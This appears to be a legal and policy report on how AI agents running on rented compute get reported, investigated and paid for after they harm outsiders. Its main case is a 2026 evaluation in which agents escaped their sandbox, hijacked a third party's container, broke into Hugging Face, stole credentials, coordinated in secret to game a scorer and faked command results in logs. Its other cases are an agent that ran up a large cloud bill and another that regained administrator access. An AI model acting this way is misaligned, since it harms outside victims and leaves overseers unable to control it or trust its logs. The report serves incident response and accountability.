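California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law and is alone in requiring an annual outside audit, starting in 2028.

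All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents". *MIT Technology Review* examined them in its September 2026 article *Who's liable when AI agents go rogue?*. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), the laws cover incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risks. That description is slightly too narrow for California, because SB 53 also counts any loss of control over a frontier model or theft of model weights that kills or injures even one person.

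California gives developers 15 days to report to its Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's deadline is 72 hours, and reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The ROME case would probably fail both parts of the test. The model uses about 3 billion weights at a time, so by the formula above its training would need more than 5,000 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, over 300 times as many as in the 70-billion-weight example. The reported harm was also limited to wasted computing power and an open tunnel, with no injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor might call the tunnel an attempt to subvert the developer's controls, but would still have to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

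California's treatment of a renter that tunes a very large open model is less clear. When SB 53 measures a model's size, it adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. The state could therefore argue that a company that tuned such a model on a few million tokens had trained a frontier model, while the company could argue that it had only adapted one. Neither reading would impose duties on the company that rented out the GPUs. Google and Microsoft have duties for the frontier models they develop, but SB 53 does not require them to report on their cloud customers.

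Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told *MIT Technology Review* that the law was not ready for this year's attacks by AI agents, and that developers will have to report only the most serious incidents, those that cause immediate harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Outside researchers later found that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the May incidents and, according to the magazine, probably had no legal duty to disclose any of the three.

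A higher threshold is useful because models often fail in small ways during testing, and an agency that received a report of every failed sandbox escape might miss the important reports. But the *MIT Technology Review* article points out that smaller incidents can be dangerous precursors, which is a good reason to collect a short report whenever an agent reaches an outsider's system. These cases would be far rarer than failed escapes.

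State officials have turned to older laws instead. Alabama, California, and Montana (joined by 15 other states) are demanding information from OpenAI under consumer protection law. A Georgetown scholar quoted by the legal news service MLex (2026) considers these laws most flexible when state attorneys general use them, and points to Alabama's catch-all ban on unconscionable or misleading practices. Such laws let officials ask questions after an incident becomes public, but they do not require companies to report incidents, and legislators wrote them mainly to catch businesses that cheat their customers.

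### US federal rules and the three AI bills

US federal law places no general duty on private companies to report cyber incidents. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report them to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Others may report voluntarily, and CISA can protect their submissions from disclosure.

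That will change once CISA completes its rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Covered organisations will then have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November.

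Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) explains that the Act applies broadly across 16 critical infrastructure sectors but leaves important details of its scope to the rule. Information technology is one of these sectors, so large compute providers may be covered. But the Act is designed for organisations that suffer an incident, so if an agent on a rented server attacked a power company, the power company would be the more obvious one to report it.

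Narrower federal rules already require some companies to report incidents. A company listed on a US stock exchange, such as CoreWeave, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Defence contractors must report incidents that affect certain military information within 72 hours, and banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about serious disruptions. A compute provider could come under one of these rules because of its investors or customers, but none is aimed at GPU rental.

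Members of Congress have also proposed three AI bills, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
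- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

These main measures all apply to developers, so the bills would bind a cloud company that also develops advanced models but would probably do little to bind one that only rents out accelerators. The SAFE AI Act could still affect compute providers indirectly, because evaluators working inside a developer might ask for records that the developer's cloud provider holds.

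### The duties compared

| Law and status in December 2026 | Who is bound | What starts the duty | Timing | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models: in force | Legal provider of the model | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: start date subject to the proposed delay | Legal provider of the system; companies using it must alert that provider | Serious incident linked to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority |
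| EU NIS2: in force through national laws | Medium and large cloud and data-centre companies, among others | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | CSIRT or national authority; affected customers |
| UK 2018 regulations: in force | Cloud companies, except small ones | Substantial effect on the service | 72 hours | Information Commissioner |
| UK bill: not law | Also data centres and managed service providers | Significant incident, even without disruption | 24 and 72 hours | Regulator and NCSC; then affected customers |
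| California SB 53: in force | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; another authority in urgent cases |
| New York RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | Similar developers | Similar | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois law | Frontier developers | Similar | Annual audit from 2028, as well as incident reports | State of Illinois |
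| US CIRCIA: rule pending | Critical infrastructure organisations | Qualifying incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA |
| US securities rule: in force | Listed companies | Incident material to investors | Four business days | Public filing |

### A small firm's agent on a US-owned cloud

Suppose a Dutch software company with 12 staff rents GPUs in Frankfurt from a US-owned cloud company to train a coding agent from the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example. One night the agent scans 4,000 outside addresses, including a German hospital's, but doesn't get into any of them. The cloud company's firewall records the traffic.

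The Dutch company has used 0.007% of the original compute, so it is not the legal provider of a new general-purpose model. The coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, and it is still in development. The company is too small to be covered by NIS2. The base model's developer has no serious incident to report, because nobody has suffered serious harm and its model is below the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed.

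The cloud company is large enough to be covered by NIS2 and should have a system that can detect the scan. But scanning is not a significant incident for a cloud whose own service and data remain intact, so the company probably doesn't have to report it. The UK's rules lead to the same result, even if the cloud also has British customers. No state law applies because training the model took far fewer than 10^26 operations. CIRCIA's reporting rule is not yet in effect, and one night of scanning would hardly be material to investors.

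Suppose the agent gets into the hospital's network and shuts down its booking system for a day. If the hospital is large enough for NIS2 to apply, as most are, it must send an early warning within 24 hours. If the agent copied patient records, EU law normally also requires the hospital to notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours. The cloud company may still have nothing to report, since its own service kept running. The Dutch company has no duty under any law in the table, although its rental contract may require it to tell the cloud company.

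The hospital therefore has to report first, although it knows least about the cause. It can see an address belonging to a large cloud company, but it does not know who rented the server or that an agent was in training there. NIS2 lets companies outside its scope report incidents, threats and near misses voluntarily. If the Dutch company reported on the first night, the German authorities could warn the hospital before the agent got in.

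## Finding the cause and containing the damage after a suspected incident

When a rented server attacks other people's systems, somebody has to stop it without destroying the evidence, then find out whether an agent, an intruder, a mistake or a person caused the attack. The compute provider and the renter usually need each other's help to do this. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face from a server that belonged to neither company. The two companies did not realise they were investigating the same incident until a week after the attack ended.

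### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not running customised training. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research during six days at OpenAI's offices. It attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

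The agents had no direct internet access and could only download software packages from an internal server. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed that server, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff took it offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet through the replacement server.

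On 9 July, agents found a Modal customer's online application that ran code for anyone who submitted it. They took control of the customer's container and used it as a base. They got into Hugging Face on 11 July, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out that day and contacted Modal to have them removed from the customer's sandbox.

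| Party | What it controlled | What it detected | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The models, the test environment and the agents' full logs | Activity inside its own network on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July; the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Statement on 21 July, updates on 28 and 29 July, technical report on 26 August |
| Modal | The platform, the isolation between customers and the default settings | No alarm of its own that it has described; Hugging Face contacted it on 13 July | Confirmed on 28 July that agents had used a customer's sandbox |
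| Modal's customer | The application, who could use it and where it could connect | Unknown | No statement in the published accounts |
| Hugging Face | Its own servers, credentials and dataset processing | The intrusion, through its own AI-assisted monitoring | Notice on 16 July and a report to the police; technical timeline on 27 July |

### Modal's position

In *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, Modal maintains that the agents never compromised its platform or the isolation between customers. It says the code ran inside the customer's own container and affected no other customer. Customers can make a sandbox reachable from the internet without a login, but this is never the default. Modal advises them to require a login, accept connections only from approved addresses and restrict outgoing traffic.

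OpenAI's report supports Modal's account of the platform's security, but the two companies' accounts are less clear about how open the customer's application was. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the customer's code "had a vulnerability". Modal's note describes an application deliberately built to run anyone's code. OpenAI agrees that the application needed no login, but its timeline also mentions agents sharing an API key, a kind of password for software, for it.

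Even if the platform was secure, the agents used a server on it in an attack for more than four days. They first ran code there at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July. Modal has not said whether its own network monitoring detected anything during that time. The customer could have made the server much less useful to the agents by limiting its outgoing connections.

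Hugging Face's investigation depended on agent logs left in the sandbox. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions from those logs. Hugging Face retrieved them while fighting off the attack. Deleting the container to stop the agents might have destroyed the logs.

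### Where the accounts disagree

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to its August report, however, the alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

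OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face a few days earlier as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this under 16 July, while OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July.

The two accounts also differ slightly on when the attack started. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, six hours before the first code execution that OpenAI confirmed in the Modal customer's container. Both times could be right, because Hugging Face also counts submissions to the application.

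Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access, but METR found that activity had already dropped sharply. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and METR does not know why. The remaining agents still downloaded Hugging Face's source code almost a day later.

The most important disagreement about cause is over what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they had already found a way to calculate the flags. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

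METR's explanation is more convincing because METR examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. However, it delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and warns that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view.

The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. Hiding the solutions better would not stop agents that are trying to fool a scorer. Removing impossible tasks might help under either explanation. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

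The two August reports also conflict over the logs. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the result of a command. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden cases.

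OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, excluded its own detection of the incident and response to it, and could redact non-public information. METR's report is therefore a useful independent check on what the agents did, but not on why OpenAI let the tests continue after the alert on 27 June.

### From the first alarm to the restart

When someone trains an agent on rented GPUs, the response to a suspected incident could follow these steps, some of which will overlap. If lives are at risk, the provider should cut the power immediately.

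1. Isolate the job. The provider can block a server's internet connections without the renter's help, but it may be unable to single out one sandbox. The renter can freeze that sandbox, although this will not stop a program that has escaped from it. If the provider switches off the whole server, the renter loses everything in GPU memory, including all training since the last saved copy. A job on 16 GPUs that last saved three hours ago would lose 48 GPU-hours. Blocking only outside traffic avoids this, provided the servers can still reach each other and their storage. Even the 1,120 gigabytes held in memory during full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model take under two minutes to save at 10 gigabytes per second.

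2. Preserve evidence that will soon disappear. The renter copies the sandbox's files, running programs and open connections before deleting it, and saves the current model. The provider exports its network and login records. It may also be able to copy a virtual machine's ordinary memory, but usually not the GPU's, and it cannot read memory protected by confidential computing. A provider acting alone gets no record of the agent's task. A renter acting alone may have only a log that the agent has altered.

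3. Revoke credentials. The renter cancels the agent's keys, the provider cancels compromised logins to the rental account, and outside services cancel their own. If the provider acts alone, the agent's keys to other companies' systems still work. If a stolen key is in active use, revoking it should not wait for the evidence. Investigators also need to replace any key that can create new credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to make themselves administrators again.

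4. Exchange logs. Each side sends the other the times, network addresses and account names it has found. Hugging Face's investigation turned up an OpenAI server name and an outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. If Hugging Face had found these by 17 July, comparing notes during OpenAI's first contact could have linked the cases three days sooner.

5. Test rival explanations. Only the renter can check what the agent was told and which commands it ran, while the provider can check for strange logins and connections. If either decides alone, it may blame the agent for an intruder's work or the reverse.

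6. Warn victims. The provider can find their addresses in its traffic records, and the renter can find other targets in the agent's commands. A renter working only from its own logs can miss attacks by a program that kept running after its episode ended. A provider can miss data that the agent left on public websites. In September, the outside researchers behind Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from public web links. These had been online for over two months and contained Hugging Face credentials, which the company had already revoked.

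7. Decide when to restart. The renter decides whether the model is fit to run, and the provider decides whether to reopen the connection. Neither should do so until they know how the traffic got out and have tested the new block. If the renter restarts alone, the provider may still be blocking the job's legitimate traffic. If the provider reopens the connection alone, a faulty agent may resume its attack.

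OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows how the last step can go wrong. Its staff had closed the routes they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents were cooperating through the package server. An agent found another way out within hours of the restart.

The second response was also slow at first. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying server. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every job using the research model's family, but it found another version on 29 July. It now reviews each type of job separately before allowing these models to run again.

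### Telling an agent's act from other causes

When a training server raises an alarm, an investigator should look for evidence of an intruder before blaming the agent. Fireworks AI, the training platform that Cursor used, and Brev, NVIDIA's service for renting GPUs, both suffered breaches in autumn 2026. An intruder in a platform like these might be able to run commands that neither the renter's staff nor its agent issued.

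| Possible cause | What investigators would expect to find | A useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own act | A command from the same sandbox just before the connection, which the task did not require | Repeat the task with the same model version in a sealed sandbox |
| Stolen credential | A valid login from an unfamiliar address, or machines nobody ordered | Ask the credential's owner, then revoke it and see whether the activity stops |
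| Outside intrusion | An unknown program running outside every sandbox | Pause all the agents and see whether the activity continues |
| Misconfiguration | A setting that let the traffic out, perhaps after a recent change | Correct the setting, then look for whatever generated the traffic |
| Person's instruction | An order in the prompt, a task file or a message the agent read | Repeat the task without that text |

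None of these tests is conclusive alone. Traffic that continues while the agents are paused could come from a program that an agent started earlier. Rare behaviour may not recur unless investigators repeat the task hundreds of times. It is usually quicker to match each alarm to a command from the same sandbox, which the ROME team could have done with better records.

An incident can also have several causes at once. For Hugging Face, the July attack was an outside intrusion with stolen credentials. The Modal customer had left its application open. OpenAI's staff had told the agents to hack, but only the assigned program and only through a specified flaw. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and they also gave one another assignments. Investigators therefore need to establish who or what started each stage, because the cause may differ from one company's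 systems to the next.

A victim can work out some of what happened without the other side's logs. Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correctly identified an autonomous agent from its speed and pattern of work. But the company did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. It could not have learned from its own servers that the agent was taking a test.

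The volume of evidence is also a problem. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it submitted. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. A renter or provider should choose and test such a model before an incident.

Investigators who find that an agent acted on its own still need to find out why. OpenAI's review of one training run behind the research model found that the model probed systems outside its tasks more often as training went on, and that training sometimes rewarded this. METR's investigation did not cover training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents.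 METR also suggests retraining models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. A renter could run this test on its own fine-tuning, but only the base model's developer could run it on the original training.

### The minimum shared record

The gaps in the July investigation suggest what a provider and a renter should agree to record before a job starts.

| Record | Who keeps it | Why investigators need it |
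|---|---|---|
| Time of every action in UTC, from synchronised clocks | Both | METR's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so it had to estimate when each action happened |
| Account, job and sandbox identifiers | Provider for the account; renter for jobs and sandboxes | Investigators can trace a connection to one sandbox instead of a whole account |
| Network flows: source, destination, port, start, end and amount of data | Provider | The agent cannot easily alter a record kept outside the server |
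| Tool calls, their results and everything the agent was told | Renter, outside the agent's reach | Investigators can separate the agent's choices from a person's orders |
| Exact model version, with a hash of its weights | Renter | Staff can find every running copy and repeat the task with the right one |

Investigators need network flows as well as a record of tool calls, because an agent may falsify the results of those calls, as METR found. Records can also go missing by accident. METR estimates that it was missing a little under 10% of the agents' message-board activity for the main period, partly because resetting a container erased some of the agent's recent history.

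The retention period should be at least six months. OpenAI traced the agents' first unauthorised file on the package server to 20 April, 91 days before it linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face. A 30-day limit would have erased everything from April and May, and a 90-day limit would have been one day too short to cover that first file. Some victims learn even later. The founders of the startup Parse found out on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June.

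Storing six months of these records need not cost much. If a server opens a million connections a day and each entry takes 200 bytes, the flow log reaches about 36 gigabytes in 180 days. A transcript of five million tokens takes about 20 megabytes at four bytes per token, so 1,300 transcripts would take about 26 gigabytes. Copies of a server's memory are far larger and can contain passwords, so it makes sense to keep them only after an alarm. Once either side suspects an incident, both should stop deleting records from the affected period.

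The two companies can investigate without exchanging all their records. If the renter gives each sandbox its own network address, it can send the provider only the suspected sandbox's address and a time window. The provider can then return the matching connections without seeing the training data or the agent's task, and the renter can compare them with its own log.

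## Who pays: contract terms, negligence, criminal law and insurance

When an agent causes a loss, the rental contract largely determines how the compute provider and the renter share it, and standard terms put most of it on the renter. An outside victim is not a party to that contract and must rely on general law, usually negligence, which US courts have barely begun to apply to AI agents.

### Usage charges when an agent places the order

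A cloud company bills for what an account uses, even if a thief or an AI agent ordered it. AWS requires customers to pay these charges without deducting any claim they have against it, and may charge 1.5% monthly interest on late payments. CoreWeave automatically charges invoices under $20,000 to the customer's card, so a small renter may pay before anyone investigates.

In May 2026, an agent ran up an AWS bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. Its operator had asked it to index DN42, a hobbyist network where people practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026), a participant in that network, describes the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The same billing rules would apply to an agent that was training a model, though this one was not.

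According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to the AWS account. The agent rented five large servers, then ran its set-up template repeatedly, which ordered duplicates. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work. AWS later cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894.

The operator argued in chat messages that a refund was due because the agent, rather than a person, had made the mistake, and concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". AWS's rule on unauthorised account activity doesn't support that argument, so the reduction appears to have been discretionary, and other customers can't count on one.

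A stolen key can have the same effect. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers used its keys to run Claude models. AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so a budget alert may arrive after the money has been spent. AWS's command log records orders for new machines within minutes. A renter should therefore set alerts on those orders and block its agents from placing expensive ones.

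A customer may still owe fees while its service is suspended. AWS customers owe any fees AWS bills for the suspension period. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave cancels the fees for suspended services, unless a court or regulator requires the suspension solely because OpenAI broke the contract.

### Indemnities, disclaimers and caps

AWS customers agree to indemnify AWS, which means they must cover its losses from outsiders' claims about their use of the service, including "any activities under your AWS account". AWS does not have to show that the customer was careless. If a victim's lawyers subpoena AWS's records, the customer also pays for AWS's lawyers and the hours its staff spend responding. In return, the customer can control the defence and any settlement.

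Disclaimers limit what the renter can claim from the provider. AWS supplies its services "as is", and CoreWeave supplies them "as is" and "as available". In its cloud agreement, NVIDIA "accepts no responsibility or liability for User Content". A renter would struggle to argue that these terms promised a network that would stop a stray agent.

AWS also caps each side's total liability to the other at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the liability. Neither side can recover lost profits or indirect losses, but these limits do not apply to indemnity payments or usage charges. The cap therefore limits most claims by a renter against AWS, but not the two largest sums the renter is likely to owe AWS.

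Who pays can depend on where the customer is located. AWS's *What's Changed* records that AWS revised these clauses on 9 September 2025, with separate terms for customers in the EU. Those customers do not have to indemnify AWS to the extent that its gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the loss, and the cap does not limit either side's liability for its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Australian small businesses have a similar exception to the indemnity. For them, gross negligence means that an employee with authority to bind AWS wilfully disregarded an obvious and serious risk. US customers do not have this exception, although the indemnity applies only as far as the law permits.

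Large customers can also obtain promises from the provider. In one contract, CoreWeave agrees to defend the customer against outsiders' claims over a security incident, except to the extent that the customer or its users caused it. An attack by the customer's own agent would probably fall within that exception. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave makes OpenAI responsible for unauthorised access "to or through" its environment, unless CoreWeave's breach of its security standards caused the access.

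Providers have had little reason to test these clauses. CoreWeave's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts from 2026, reports no material claims so far under its indemnities. Future disputes may also produce few precedents, because AWS's US customers must take most of them to arbitration instead of court.

### Negligence claims by outsiders

A victim who sues for negligence in the US must generally prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage that the law compensates. The details vary by state.

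The renter is the most natural defendant because it chose the agent's task, supplied the tools and could restrict the network. Courts commonly recognise a duty to avoid creating unreasonable risks for others. To decide whether a precaution was reasonable, some use a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

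Suppose blocking an agent's outgoing connections would have cost $2,000 in staff time, and there was a 1% chance of an attack causing $500,000 of damage. The expected loss is $5,000, so the renter should have blocked them. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is only $500 and, under the formula, the renter would not be negligent. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the example shows why a finding of negligence depends so much on how likely the harm looked beforehand.

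eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) quotes several law professors on this problem. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington said that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent for the July intrusion, but that later defendants could not. Proving that a company could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". For renters that train agents with tools, there was a published warning even earlier, because the ROME paper appeared in December 2025.

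The victim has to prove carelessness because courts do not yet treat an agent like an employee. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston noted that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah said some people favour strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, while others prefer negligence. Strict liability would help victims who cannot see how a company trained its agent, but it would make a small renter pay for an accident that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

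A negligence claim against the compute provider is likely to fail for lack of a duty of care. US courts do not usually require a company to protect people from someone else's conduct unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or helped create the danger. Renting out an ordinary server probably meets neither condition. The victim would also have to show that a careful provider would have noticed the attack and stopped it in time.

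Causation is the main difficulty in a claim against the developer of the base model. Tokson said that judges and juries could apply the standard of care used in product design. The victim would then have to show that a flaw in the original model caused the attack, and the developer could blame the renter's further training, especially if the renter's scoring had rewarded the behaviour. An open-source licence that disclaims liability would not defeat the claim, since the victim never accepted it. In July, OpenAI had both developed and operated the models, so it could not blame a separate renter.

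Even if the defendant was careless, a victim may recover little. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and nothing physical was damaged. A patient injured because an agent shut down a hospital's equipment would have a better claim than a company that lost sales and spent $500,000 on investigators. Courts disagree about whether deleted or stolen data counts as a purely financial loss. New EU rules will let individuals claim for injury and some damage to property or data caused by defective software, without proving carelessness. The rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and do not compensate companies.

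### Alerts, complaints and the right to suspend

An earlier alert makes it much harder for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. It also changes the result of the negligence formula, because once an alarm shows that a server is attacking a hospital, serious harm is likely and blocking the connection is almost no burden. But an alert that only the renter saw doesn't show what the provider knew.

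A victim's complaint is stronger evidence against the provider, because the victim identifies a particular server and asks for action. But ignoring the complaint can only cause damage that comes afterwards. If an agent did $300,000 of damage before the complaint and $200,000 after it, the provider's failure to respond caused at most $200,000 of the damage.

A right to suspend the renter does not by itself create a duty to third parties, and AWS's agreement gives them no general right to enforce it. But a provider that knew of an attack and had the power to suspend the renter could not claim it was unable to act. CoreWeave would have a better excuse if the attack came from OpenAI's servers, because its contract with OpenAI forbids nearly all suspensions. A court might still ask whether CoreWeave could have warned OpenAI or the victim.

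### A $500,000 loss under two findings

Suppose a renter pays its compute provider $120,000 a year, all for the servers it uses to train an agent. The agent breaks into an outside company, which suffers a recoverable loss of $500,000. The rental contract follows AWS's wording, so it caps liability at $120,000. This example leaves out legal costs.

In one version, a court finds that the renter was negligent because it left outbound access open and the provider did nothing wrong. The victim can collect the full $500,000 from the renter, because the cap limits only what the renter and provider owe each other. If the victim sues the provider instead and the claim settles for $500,000, the renter must cover the full amount under the indemnity. If the contract applied the cap to the indemnity, the provider would have to pay $380,000 of the settlement itself.

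In the other version, the court finds that the provider owed the victim a duty and breached it by ignoring repeated alerts, and orders it to pay. The provider could still seek an indemnity from a US renter, because the clause makes no exception for the provider's own negligence. Many states enforce an indemnity for a party's own negligence only if the wording is very clear, so the renter might owe the full amount or nothing.

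For a renter in the EU, the indemnity still applies if ignoring the alerts was ordinary negligence. If it was gross negligence that caused 60% of the loss, and the renter's open network caused the rest, the renter would reimburse 40%, or $200,000.

The victim might also collect from the renter first, if the court found both companies at fault. The renter could then try to recover the money from the provider, but would have to show that the provider had breached the contract or another legal duty. In the US, the disclaimers might defeat the claim, and even if they didn't, the cap would limit it to $120,000.

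| Finding and route | Renter bears | Provider bears | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access; victim sues renter | $500,000 | $0 | Negligence law; the cap does not bind the victim |
| Open access; provider settles, indemnity outside the cap | $500,000 | $0 | Contract wording |
| Open access; provider settles, indemnity under the cap | $120,000 | $380,000 | Contract wording |
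| Ignored alerts; US renter, indemnity enforced | $500,000 | $0 | State law and contract wording |
| Ignored alerts; US renter, indemnity not enforced | $0 | $500,000 | State law and contract wording |
| Ignored alerts; EU renter, gross negligence caused the whole loss | $0 | $500,000 | AWS's terms for EU customers |
| Ignored alerts; EU renter, gross negligence caused 60% | $200,000 | $300,000 | The same terms, and how the court divides the blame |
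| Both at fault; US renter pays first, then claims from provider | $380,000 to $500,000 | $0 to $120,000 | The disclaimers and the cap |

A renter with enough bargaining power should ask for the EU exception, wherever it is based, and for a cap on its indemnity. The cap would matter more than a small discount on the hourly price.

### Why prosecutors would struggle to prove intent

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offences require someone to access a computer intentionally or knowingly without authorisation. One offence covers reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. If a renter told its agent to repair a failing test and the agent broke into a hospital's computers, prosecutors might not find a person who intended the break-in.

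Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports opposing views from two former Justice Department lawyers. Kiran Raj thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company, because there was no sign that any of the companies had told their agents to enter another network. Michael Zweiback said prosecutors had laws they could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents, and that they might make an example of a company if an escaped agent caused substantial damage.

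Raj's view fits the wording of the hacking law better. Zweiback's may be right about other statutes, or about a case with worse facts. A prosecution would be easier if a person had ordered the intrusion. It might also be possible if staff learned that the agent was inside a stranger's network and deliberately let it continue, though courts would have to decide whether that counted as intentional access.

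Calo also doubted that a criminal case would succeed, eNCA reports. He said the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. US criminal law more often defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a serious risk, which would be easier to prove against a company that had dismissed earlier alerts.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the problem to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew it could. The comparison supports a civil claim more than a hacking charge, because it concerns the owner's lack of care. Victims can sue for damages under the Act, but they must prove a violation, so they face the same difficulty proving intent.

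Officials have given little sign that they plan to prosecute. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who created rogue models intending to commit a crime. Tucker found no publicly announced FBI investigation by 24 September.

### Lawsuits and official action since July 2026

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action "at this time", and two days later he called for changes to US law. Without a lawsuit, no court will decide whether OpenAI was negligent towards Hugging Face or whether Modal should have noticed the attack.

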